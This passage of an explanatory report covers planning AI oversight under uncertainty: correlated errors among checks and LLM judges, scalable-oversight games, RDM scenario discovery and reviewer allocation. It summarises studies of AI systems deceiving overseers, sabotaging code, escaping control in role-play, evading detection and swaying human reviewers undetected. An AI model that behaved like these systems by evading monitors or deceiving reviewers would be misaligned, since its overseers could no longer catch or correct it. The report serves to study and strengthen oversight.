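With *q* = 10 percent and β = 1/5, two checks both miss 2 percent of the time because of the shared cause and 0.64 percent of the time by coincidence, or 2.64 percent in total.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
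| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

The third and fourth checks barely help, because no number of similar checks can get below 2 percent. The same applies to the review teams. If a fifth of their misses had a shared cause, four teams on fleet B would let through 20 of 160 harmful actions instead of 10, and a hundred teams would still let through 16.

The systems under review can also fail together. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument relies partly on human oversight working at least as well for AI systems as for employees. The reviewers object that copies of a model share the same learned weights, so one flaw can appear in all of them. They also doubt that human review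 could keep pace with the volume of AI output.

This is an argument, and the reviewers did not measure how often it happens with AI. They cite a precedent from ordinary software, though for a related point about oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Suppose fleet B produces 10 harmful actions in a typical month, but in one month out of ten a flawed update reaches every copy and the fleet produces 310. The average is still 40, so under the even split the company still averages 10 incidents a month. But it has about 6 in a typical month and 44 in the bad one, which would overwhelm staff who can repair the damage from 12. An advantage of shared weights is that finding a flaw in one copy identifies it in all of them, and one repair can fix them all.

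Tests can overlap as well. DeepMind ran 11 tests of whether the model understood its own situation well enough to act on it. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so they counted the 11 tests as about three.

### How often do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

Companies increasingly use language models to check the work of other language models, so the value of β for such checks matters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

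This affects oversight directly, because a judge tends to mark a mistake as correct when it would have made the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Nine models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice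 version of the questions, 51 percent to 41. The finding is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

A panel of judges is therefore worth less than its size suggests. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation *r*, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

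effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91 percent of the time, and better ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost.

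Adding judges has not solved the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), a panel of 32 models judging the same kinds of task was still worth only about two votes.

Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table applies the measured correlations to two checks that each miss 10 percent.

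| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Both miss | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| One leading model, one small open model | 0.07 | 1.6% | 0.08 |
| Two small open models | 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.22 |
| Two of GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 6.0% | 0.59 |

At a correlation of 0.56, a company that multiplied the two miss rates would expect only a sixth of the true number of joint misses. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty on this dataset, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed, so difficulty does not seem to explain it. They also trained small models with a common reinforcement-learning method, and the errors became slightly less correlated, so the cause remains unknown.

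The correlation between models' errors varies greatly between tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the leading models also shared error patterns, but the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors was only 0.12. That figure comes from 62 tasks, so few that the true value could be as high as 0.36. A company cannot take β for its own monitors from either study, because neither asked models to catch harmful actions by an AI agent, where the shared blind spots could be larger or smaller.

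Correlations between pairs of checks also don't determine how often all the checks fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of bad actions and every pair jointly misses exactly 1 percent, as independent checks would. All three could still miss the same action anywhere from 0 to 1 percent of the time, whereas independent checks would do so 0.1 percent of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and shows that it matters in practice. In its test of 67 models, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. The count is small, but the 95 percent interval, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, still excludes the prediction. Some of the 17 may not be real failures, however, because an error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

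If errors do grow more alike as models improve, improving each check may not make the combination safer. *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes this in an economic model where progress removes systems' individual errors faster than the errors they share. In the beta-factor example, suppose progress cuts each check's miss rate from 10 to 5 percent but raises the shared fraction of those misses from a fifth to three fifths. The two checks then jointly miss 3.04 percent, up from 2.64 percent.

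### Oversight as the capability gap grows

When the system under review is more capable than its reviewers, the share of failures they miss may rise. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much by having language models play four games. In each game an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is trying to deceive it or escape its control. The researchers gave every model Elo ratings, as in chess, one for each role. If the opponent's rating exceeds the overseer's by *D* points,

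chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

An overseer has a 50 percent chance of success when the ratings are equal and a 9 percent chance when it is rated 400 points lower. In the fleet example, a team that catches half of fleet B's failures would catch a quarter of them if fleet B's rating rose by 191 points relative to the team's.

Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general capability, as measured by a public leaderboard. They estimated how often a model could oversee one 400 leaderboard points stronger, allowing it to work through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next.

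| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Overseer |

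The debate result is weaker than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the code results, stronger models produced more sabotage that worked, but the working sabotage was no harder to spot, so these results are less alarming than they seem.

This is weak evidence about what fleet B's reviewers would miss. The opponents misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are several generations old. The estimates also extrapolate from the fitted lines and assume that each step in a chain succeeds or fails independently, so a blind spot shared by every step would make the estimates too optimistic.

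### When capability helps the overseers

In three of the four games, overseers gained more from added capability than their opponents did. Higher capability could therefore lead to fewer missed failures, because better models help reviewers search logs, test code and question suspicious actions. If the high failure rate always came with strong review, expected incidents in the example with three teams on fleet B would fall to 12.1 a month, about half the figure when failure rate and review strength are independent.

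Faster improvement does not guarantee good oversight today. In Wargames, the overseers improved while their opponents hardly did, but the estimated success rate was the lowest of the four because the opponents' ratings started much higher.

Better tools improve oversight only if companies use them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, and notes that a company may forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. Automating research could narrow or widen the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

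Barrett and colleagues warn of a circular dependence when AI systems help write the code that later monitors them. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a mathematical model of this loop. It divides the work that AI systems do on their successors into a cooperative part, which helps improve oversight, and an uncooperative part, which makes later systems harder to oversee. As AI gets stronger, it gets better at both detecting misbehaviour and evading detection.

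Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, the uncooperative part settles at about 25 percent of all the work. It falls just below 10 percent, EleutherAI's threshold for high risk, which it admits is arbitrary, if cooperative work accidentally produces half as much uncooperative AI as assumed, or if detection and repair are three to six times as effective. EleutherAI considers both success and failure plausible. Its model assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. This assumption makes the forecast more pessimistic. The model is more useful for finding which parameters change the outcome than for predicting the outcome. The accidental production of uncooperative AI affects the model's results more than the contest between evasion and detection does.

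A laboratory deciding how to divide its compute does not know the direction of the link either. Faster progress may raise the hazard but also make safety research more productive.

### Planning for dependence

The easiest remedy is to write scenarios around causes. The company could suppose that fleet B's model is more capable than its tests suggested, ask how this would change the volume of work, the failure rate and the share that reviewers miss, and include all three changes in one scenario. But someone has to judge how the cause affects each parameter, and the method cannot cover a cause that nobody thought of. Trying every combination of parameter values avoids that problem but quickly becomes unwieldy, since five parameters with three values each make 243 scenarios.

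In robust optimisation, the uncertainty set has to include the combinations of parameter values that can occur together. A box set includes the case where there are 160 harmful actions and each team on B lets through 75 percent, so the worst-case plan puts five teams on B and guarantees at most 58 incidents a month. A budgeted set that allows only one of the two parameters to go wrong leads to four teams on B and a guarantee of at most 20, but that plan has 60.6 incidents a month if both go wrong. A planner who uses a budgeted set should therefore limit how many causes can go wrong instead of how many parameters, and let each cause change every parameter it affects.

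A correlated set can also reduce the resources a plan needs by excluding combinations of parameter values that the evidence rules out. If the company knew that fleet B's reviewers would be strong whenever its failure rate was high, it could safely use the plan with four teams. But learning this takes paired data on both parameters, and a company with two fleets has only two pairs.

Planners without that data can calculate bounds that hold under every possible dependence. For three teams on fleet B, expected incidents lie between 12.1 and 34.4, provided the individual probabilities are right. Two checks that each miss 10 percent may together miss anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. Such bounds are often too wide to be useful, and in this case they don't rule out that the second check adds nothing.

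The company can narrow them by running both checks on the same planted failures. Out of 1,000 planted failures, it should expect both checks to miss about 10 if the checks are independent and about 26 if a fifth of the misses have a shared cause. For AI checks, it should repeat the runs, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) did when it had each model answer every question five times. The planted failures must also include kinds that the people planting them would not normally think of, or the test may leave out the same kinds of failures that the checks miss.

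The remaining option is to use checks that fail for different reasons. Li, Yu and Li improved panels of five and seven judges by replacing at most two members. The replacements raised a measure of how varied the panel's errors were by 25 to 56 percent, and accuracy rose slightly. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Finding such swaps requires examples with trusted answers.

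A panel with more effective votes can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, up from 90 percent. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok had only 1.4 effective votes and was right 93.3 percent of the time.

A company could instead accept a verdict when two judges agree and send disagreements to a person. At the average accuracies and correlations in that study, two leading models would agree on a wrong verdict in 5.5 percent of cases and disagree in 11 percent. Replacing one of them with a small open model would cut the shared errors to 4.8 percent but send 35 percent of cases to a person. When reviewers are scarce, the replacement is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents are very harmful.

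Human reviewers are one source of errors that differ from the AI panel's. Kohli found 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes among human annotators, about twice as many as in the AI panel. But human reviewers are not fully independent of the systems they review, since models in DeepMind's tests swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time. A fixed limit on what fleet B can access avoids that weakness because no one has to judge the agent's explanation, though it also blocks some useful work.

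Even a weak check can be worth adding if its misses are unrelated to those of the existing reviewers. Suppose fleet B produces 160 harmful actions a month and three teams review them all. Each team misses half, and a fifth of those misses come from a cause the teams share. Together they let through 26 a month. A fourth team of the same kind would reduce this to 20, but so would an unrelated check that caught only 23 percent of those 26.

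## How are scenarios built and used to stress-test a plan?

A computer can run hundreds of scenarios in a moment, but a company cannot tell from a list of results what to change in its plan. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, is a procedure for using such runs to improve a plan. It relies on exploratory modelling, which means running a model under many different assumptions to see when a plan works, rather than once under the best guess to make a forecast.

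### The four steps

Lempert and colleagues describe RDM as a cycle of four steps. Participants first agree on their goals, the candidate plans, the uncertain parameters and a model that connects them. Analysts then run each plan through the model under many combinations of parameter values. Next they search the results for the conditions in which a plan misses its goals. Participants may then use those conditions to design a better plan and return to the first step, or to compare what each plan costs and what it protects against. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this mixture of debate and computation "deliberation with analysis."

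The company can go through the cycle with its two fleets. It starts with the even split and a tolerance of 20 incidents a month, and it is unsure about three numbers. Fleet B may produce 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 harmful actions a month. Fleet A may produce 20, 30, 40 or 50. Each team on fleet B may let through 50, 55, 60, 65 or 70 percent of the harmful actions that reach it, while the teams on fleet A still let through half. That makes 100 combinations, and in each of them

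incidents per month = *A* × (½)³ + *B* × *q*³

where *A* and *B* are the two fleets' harmful actions and *q* is the share that each team on B lets through. The even split leads to more than 20 incidents in 31 of the 100 runs.

Real studies often use thousands or millions of runs, according to PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam. RAND has used RDM mostly for water, energy and coastal planning, but also for allocating limited resources. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies it to choosing a mix of munitions.

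### Finding the conditions for failure

Scenario discovery is the search for a short description of the cases in which a plan fails. The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. *REDS* (2019) calls it the state of the art for this purpose.

PRIM treats each run as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and begins with a box that holds every run. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side of the box, which means dropping the highest or lowest values of one parameter. It makes the cut that leaves the box with the largest share of failures, and repeats until another cut would make the box too small. The analyst chooses how much each cut removes and the smallest share of the runs that a box may hold. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (2015)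 sets out both settings formally.

The method is patient because each cut is small. At 5 percent per cut, ten cuts leave about 60 percent of the runs, so one poor cut does little damage. Three cuts that each removed half the runs would leave only an eighth. But according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), very small cuts can lead PRIM to trim the ends off a range that should have stayed whole, which would make a parameter look important when it is not.

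Analysts judge a box by its density, the share of runs inside it that fail, and its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains. On the company's runs, PRIM's first three cuts remove the cases in which fleet B produces 10, 20 and 40 harmful actions, because none of those cases fail. The company can stop there or cut further in either of two ways.

| Box | Runs | Failures | Density | Coverage |
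|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 31 | 31% | 100% |
| B produces at least 80 | 40 | 31 | 78% | 100% |
| B produces at least 80, and its teams let through at least 60% | 24 | 23 | 96% | 74% |
| B produces 160 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 65% |

The third box is the most useful to the company. In it, the even split does poorly when fleet B fails often and reviewers miss many of the failures. The company can test for both conditions by sampling fleet B's actions and by planting known failures to see how many the reviewers catch. Fleet A's failure rate does not appear in any of the boxes, so the company gains little by measuring it more precisely.

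That box still misses eight failures, all in runs where fleet B produces 160 harmful actions and its reviewers are fairly good. A box can't follow the true boundary, which slopes because the plan can fail even with better reviewers when the fleet produces more harmful actions. *REDS* lists a variant of PRIM that allows slanted boundaries, but its rules combine several parameters and are harder to explain to a manager. Decision trees are another option. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that they often achieve better density and coverage than PRIM, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. With either method, an analyst should check the result on fresh runs, because an algorithm that chooses the cuts that look best on the existing runs will sometimes choose one that looks good only by chance.

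### Revising the plan

Once the company knows which conditions make its plan fail, it can return to the first step with new plans. It could move a team from fleet A to fleet B, or give fleet B less work until testers have measured its failure rate.

| Plan | Runs above 20 incidents | Fleet B's work given up |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 31 | None |
| Two teams on A, four on B | 26 | None |
| Even split, B at half volume | 11 | Half |
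| Even split, B at a quarter of its volume | 0 | Three quarters |

Moving a team helps less than it seems, because the new plan is more sensitive to how many harmful actions fleet A produces. With only two teams on fleet A, the plan fails in nine runs when A produces 50 harmful actions and in four when A produces 20, compared with eight and seven under the even split. A company that switched plans would therefore have a reason to measure fleet A after all, which is why RDM repeats the search for each new plan.

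Cutting fleet B's volume to a quarter removes every failure but gives up most of the fleet's work. Suppose a month with more than 20 incidents would hurt the company five times as much as losing that work for a month. The cut is then worthwhile if the even split has more than a 20 percent chance of exceeding the tolerance. The company and its auditor would still have to discuss probability, but only whether that chance is above 20 percent.

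### A completed analysis of emissions policy

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) did this kind of analysis for climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. Economists estimate the best pace of emissions cuts with models that join a climate simulation to an economic one, but they disagree about almost every part of these models. Rennels and colleagues combined five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming into 100 possible worlds (5 × 2 × 2 × 5).

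For each world, they worked out the best path of emissions cuts from 2020 to 2300, which produced 100 candidate plans. They then tested every plan in every world and calculated the regret for each of the 10,000 pairs. Within each world, they averaged over the parameters that had agreed probabilities, so only disagreements about the model's structure remained as separate cases.

The plan with the smallest maximum regret reaches net zero emissions in 2050. About 80 percent of the candidates get there later, and 30 percent get there after 2100. Across all 10,000 pairs, peak warming averages 2.6°C and ranges from 1.8 to 5°C. Under the minimax-regret plan, it averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C. These warming figures are averages within each world, so an unlucky draw of the climate parameters could still bring more warming.

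Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon leads to about four times the average regret, and about fifteen times the maximum regret, of emitting that much too little. Rennels and colleagues grouped the results by the components of each world instead of using PRIM. The highest regrets came from worlds in which warming permanently slows economic growth, rather than reducing output only in the year it occurs. The analysis therefore produced a plan, the conditions that make the alternatives dangerous, and the research priority of finding out whether climate damage to growth persists.

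Rennels and colleagues also calculated the plan that does best on average if all 100 worlds are equally likely. It reaches zero nearly thirty years later. They present this as a difference between averaging and avoiding regret, but their definitions suggest that the gap arises because they built this plan specially for the average and left it out of the regret comparison. Among the 100 candidates they did compare, the one with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. Because regret compares every plan in a world with the same best result, that candidate must also have the highest average welfare. Choosing the best plan on average from those 100 candidates would therefore also have led to 2050. The two regret rules do differ after 2050, when the minimax plan moves quickly to removing carbon dioxide from the air and the plan with the lowest average regret waits several decades.

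### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by scoring each threat for likelihood and impact and giving priority to those that score highest. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this method works poorly for AI. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Nobody can credibly say whether a new AI threat falls within such limits.

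A correct ranking can also lead to the wrong preparations. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, so the government expected a pandemic. But its preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, and Mengesha and colleagues say this is why the response to COVID-19 failed.

If the company gives a 2 percent chance to fleet B producing 160 harmful actions a month, the risk scores 3.2, far below the 40 that fleet A produces every month. That score leaves out how much a change of plan would help. If the company has four teams on A and two on B, moving one team from A to B would prevent 17.5 incidents a month in the bad case and add only 1.25 if fleet B produced 10. RDM starts from that comparison. Ranking threats by score takes much less work, though, and is a reasonable way to decide which to study first when the company has counted enough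 failures to know the likelihoods.

### The Arcadia pilot

In the summer of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried an alternative in a pilot for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a UK organisation. They asked which government capabilities would be useful across many different AI crises. They chose four classes of threat and described each with three yes-or-no questions, or axes.

| Threat class | Axes |
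|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Is the capability in few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised? Is the capability in few hands? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the capability in few hands? Does the AI act without human approval? |

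Three axes with two answers each give eight combinations per class, and the team looked for a published scenario to fit each one. When several fitted, the team chose the most severe. The design implies 32 scenarios, but the paper lists the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

A capability in the pilot is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For each capability in each scenario, raters first judged whether the crisis creates a need for it. If so, they judged whether a competent government could put it into use in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The team drew up 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice.

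The team then applied five decision rules to the same ratings. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability passes a test.

| Rule | The capability must |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at the cost of money and effort only |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
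| Worst-case | Do the same in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising government institutions and joint international action at or near the top. If that held up, a government could start preparing before deciding how cautious to be. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off deployed systems came first with 32 percent. Coordination helps in most crises but seldom settles one, while containment helps in fewer crises but settles them more often.

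Mengesha and colleagues call their evidence "arguably underpowered" and say they are not strongly committed to the specific ranking. With 28 scenarios, the 4 percent is a single scenario. The rules also agree partly because four of the five include capabilities that help only partly, so they count many of the same cases. The stricter fifth rule is the one that changed the order.

Another result, which would matter more for allocation if a fuller study confirmed it, is that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Unlike a company adding review teams, a government that needed all 12 would get little from the first 11, so spending a little on each could be the worst choice. Loss of control also had the widest gap between the capabilities a crisis would require and those a government could improvise, at 62 percent, compared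 with 36 percent for cyberattacks.

The pilot follows the principles of RDM but uses raters' judgements instead of a simulation, and nobody has yet searched the results with an algorithm such as PRIM. The team says experts' time is the bottleneck, because several ratings for each of 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take thousands of judgements. It tried using language models as raters but says someone must first check them against experts.

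### Exploratory models of AI governance

Advocates of exploratory modelling want to simulate AI governance. One proposal is to model laboratories, governments and users as separate agents that follow their own rules, then use the model to search for good combinations of policies and test them in tens of thousands of futures. Another is to build open software that think tanks could adapt to their own plans, possibly with help from a consultancy. Both proposals are still outlines without a working model.

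The most developed example is EleutherAI's model of whether AI systems that help build their successors remain open to oversight. EleutherAI has published the equations and an interactive version that lets anyone change the parameters. To explore the uncertainty, it ran the model with random values for seven parameters, including how often cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative AI and how well misbehaving systems evade detection. In 35 percent of the runs, the uncooperative share of AI work stayed below EleutherAI's danger threshold of 10 percent.

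In the runs, reports of misbehaviour were also a useful but imperfect guide to whether a world was safe. When AI came to contribute as much as people to AI development, observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's in some worlds, and 60 percent of these stayed below the line, compared with 29 percent of the worlds where it was higher. But for every safe path, there was an unsafe one with observed misbehaviour within two percentage points throughout, so a good record could not prove to a planner that a laboratory was on a safe path.

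EleutherAI tested remedies, such as tripling the monitoring effort, one at a time on its central case. Faster repair alone could not push the uncooperative share below about 8 percent, because developers can fix only what they have observed. In RDM, the next step would be to run tripled monitoring through all the sampled worlds and search for the conditions in which it still fails, and EleutherAI has the model needed to do this.

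### How the choice of scenarios can mislead

A stress test can find only the weaknesses that its scenarios allow for. If the company had assumed that every team on fleet B lets through exactly half, the even split would have failed only when B produced 160 harmful actions, and 80 would have looked safe. With weaker teams, the even split fails in 11 of the 16 runs at 80 harmful actions.

The same thing has happened in the US government, where 12 of the 15 scenarios used for national emergency planning in the 2000s involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them. Their remedy is to fix the axes along which scenarios vary before writing the scenarios. They accept that another team would choose different axes, and claim only that readers can see the bias and challenge it. Their own library is biased towards severe scenarios by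 design, and most of its scenarios fit a future of rapid AI progress better than "Slow Burn", one of the British government's scenarios for 2030.

To find missing scenarios, RDM brings in people who disagree and has them add parameters and plans in each cycle. This works if the participants include people who would spot the missing scenario, but it does not help with a danger that nobody has imagined.

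Errors in the model are harder to find, because every run repeats them. The company's formula assumes that the three teams on fleet B miss things independently. If some of their misses have a shared cause, more harmful actions get through than the formula predicts, and running it a million more times would not reveal the gap. A widely shared model could spread such an error, since think tanks that all built on it would tend to make the same mistakes.

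Lempert replies that RDM uses computation to reach better decisions, not better predictions. That defence is fair when a model's error affects all plans alike, but a model can also be wrong about which plan is better. Rennels and colleagues respond more practically by varying the model's structure as well as its numbers. But both of their cost estimates come from the same older model, because they found few others that fitted their framework. If cutting emissions quickly is harder than that model implies, all 10,000 results could make fast cuts look too attractive. Their plans also never adjust as people learn more.

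Treating all scenarios alike gives each the same weight, so the results depend on which scenarios are included. If the company added a sixth value for fleet B, 320 harmful actions, the share of runs in which the even split fails would rise from 31 to 43 percent without any new evidence. EleutherAI's safe share of 35 percent also depends on such a choice. In 18 percent of its draws, it set the accidental production of uncooperative AI to at least three and a half times its central estimate. If none of those draws stays below the danger line, leaving them out would raise the safe share to about 43 percent. Minimax regret avoids weights but is sensitive to the choice of extreme cases. In the emissions study, the highest regrets depend largely on one of the five damage estimates.

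Mengesha and colleagues concede that without explicit weights, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", while explicit weights bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid. Scenario discovery partly avoids this problem because it describes the failures as well as counting them. Adding the value of 320 changes how often the even split fails, but the company would still find that the failures start when fleet B produces 80 harmful actions and its teams let through 60 percent. The company can then check whether those conditions hold.

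## Where should limited review capacity go when failure rates are unknown?

Reviewers assigned to find out how often fleet B fails could be catching harmful actions elsewhere. Reviewers usually catch more today if they work where the company expects failures, but reviewing work the company knows little about may show that next month's plan is wrong, even if it catches nothing. Statisticians call this a trade-off between exploitation (using what one knows) and exploration (learning more).

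### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose the company has one reviewer instead of six teams. The reviewer can check 200 randomly chosen actions a day and notices every failure among them. The reviewer would find an average of 0.4 failures a day on fleet A, and could find an average of 0.1, 0.4 or 1.6 a day on fleet B.

With the earlier probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent, the company expects to find only 0.15 failures a day on fleet B, so the reviewer should go to fleet A, at least for today. But if the company makes the same calculation every morning, it never checks fleet B and never finds out whether its estimate for fleet B was wrong.

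A single day on fleet B would not settle much.

| Harmful actions B produces a month | Chance that 200 checks find nothing | Average failures in 2,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 40 | 67% | 4 |
| 160 | 20% | 16 |

If a company went back to fleet A for good after one day without finding a failure, it would miss the worst case one time in five. Ten days are enough to recognise it. If fleet B produces 160 failures, the reviewer has a 99 percent chance of finding at least eight in 2,000 checks. If it produces 10, that chance is about one in 100,000.

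If fleet B produces only 10, the reviewer catches three fewer failures over the ten days than they would have on fleet A. If it produces 160, the reviewer stays there and catches 1.2 more failures a day than on fleet A. Weighted by the company's probabilities, the trial reduces the number of failures caught by an average of 2.7, then increases it by an average of 0.024 a day. The trial therefore raises the average total caught if fleet B stays in use for more than about 113 days. A company that replaces its models every three months would catch slightly fewer failures on average by running it.

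The problem is milder with six teams, because every split worth considering keeps at least two of them on fleet B. Two teams would catch 7.5, 30 or 120 harmful actions a month, depending on the failure rate, so the company would learn the rate from ordinary review work. A company needs to set aside review capacity for exploration mainly when it has so little that some systems might get none.

### Checking where the failure rate could be highest

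The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule lets a planner explore without prior probabilities. For each system, the planner calculates an upper bound, the highest failure rate the evidence still allows, and sends the next check to the system with the highest bound. A system can have a high bound because it fails often or because it has rarely been checked. Checking it is useful in both cases, since the reviewer will either catch failures or lower the bound.

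Fleet A's long record puts the upper bound on its failure rate close to 0.2 percent. After 200 clean actions, fleet B's bound is still 1.5 percent by the rule of three, so the reviewer stays with fleet B. Its bound falls to 0.2 percent after 1,500 clean actions. If fleet B's true failure rate were 0.8 percent, the chance of 1,500 clean actions in a row would be about one in 170,000. Standard versions of the allocation rule also raise the confidence level over time, so a neglected fleet's bound slowly rises again and the reviewer eventually returns to it.

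*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) applies the rule to companies that use AI predictions for tasks such as surveys and quality audits. The predictions are cheap but unreliable, so the company pays people for true answers to some of the questions and uses those answers to correct the AI's average. It must decide which questions people should answer.

What matters for each question is its difficulty *A*, the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. If the company knew every difficulty, the best allocation would follow a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

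number of human answers ∝ √(*w* × *A* / *c*)

Here *w* is the question's importance and *c* is the cost of one answer. A question four times as difficult as another gets twice as many answers. Since the company does not know the difficulties, the algorithm estimates them as it goes. It starts by collecting a few answers to every question, three in the experiments. For each question it then estimates how much weight the AI's predictions deserve and how much variation remains, and it computes an index:

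index = *w* × (estimated *A* + allowance for uncertainty) / (*c* × *n*²)

The algorithm requests the next answer for the question with the highest index. In the formula, *n* is the number of answers the question already has, and it is squared to reflect how quickly the benefit of another answer falls. The algorithm updates its estimates after each answer and continues until the money runs out.

Ye and colleagues prove that the loss from not knowing the difficulties shrinks quickly as the budget grows, but the proof does not cover the simpler allowance used in their experiments. In simulations with 100 questions, the algorithm matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7 percent fewer human answers. On a real survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 people, with GPT-4.1-mini predicting each person's answers, the saving was at most 4.5 percent.

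Adaptive allocation can improve on an equal split only when questions differ. The hardest survey question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, but it warranted only about three times as many answers, because the best number of answers grows with the square root of difficulty. The equal split was more accurate when the researchers altered the data to make all questions equally difficult. When they made importance, cost and difficulty vary together, adaptive allocation had up to 40 percent less error than the equal split.

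On the original survey, the equal split was also more accurate with budgets below about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question. The algorithm did worse mainly because of 25 yes-or-no questions. When the early answers to one of them happened to agree, the algorithm treated the question as easy and moved on while its estimate was still wrong. The company that moves on from fleet B after one clean day makes the same mistake.

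### Estimating an average and catching rare harms

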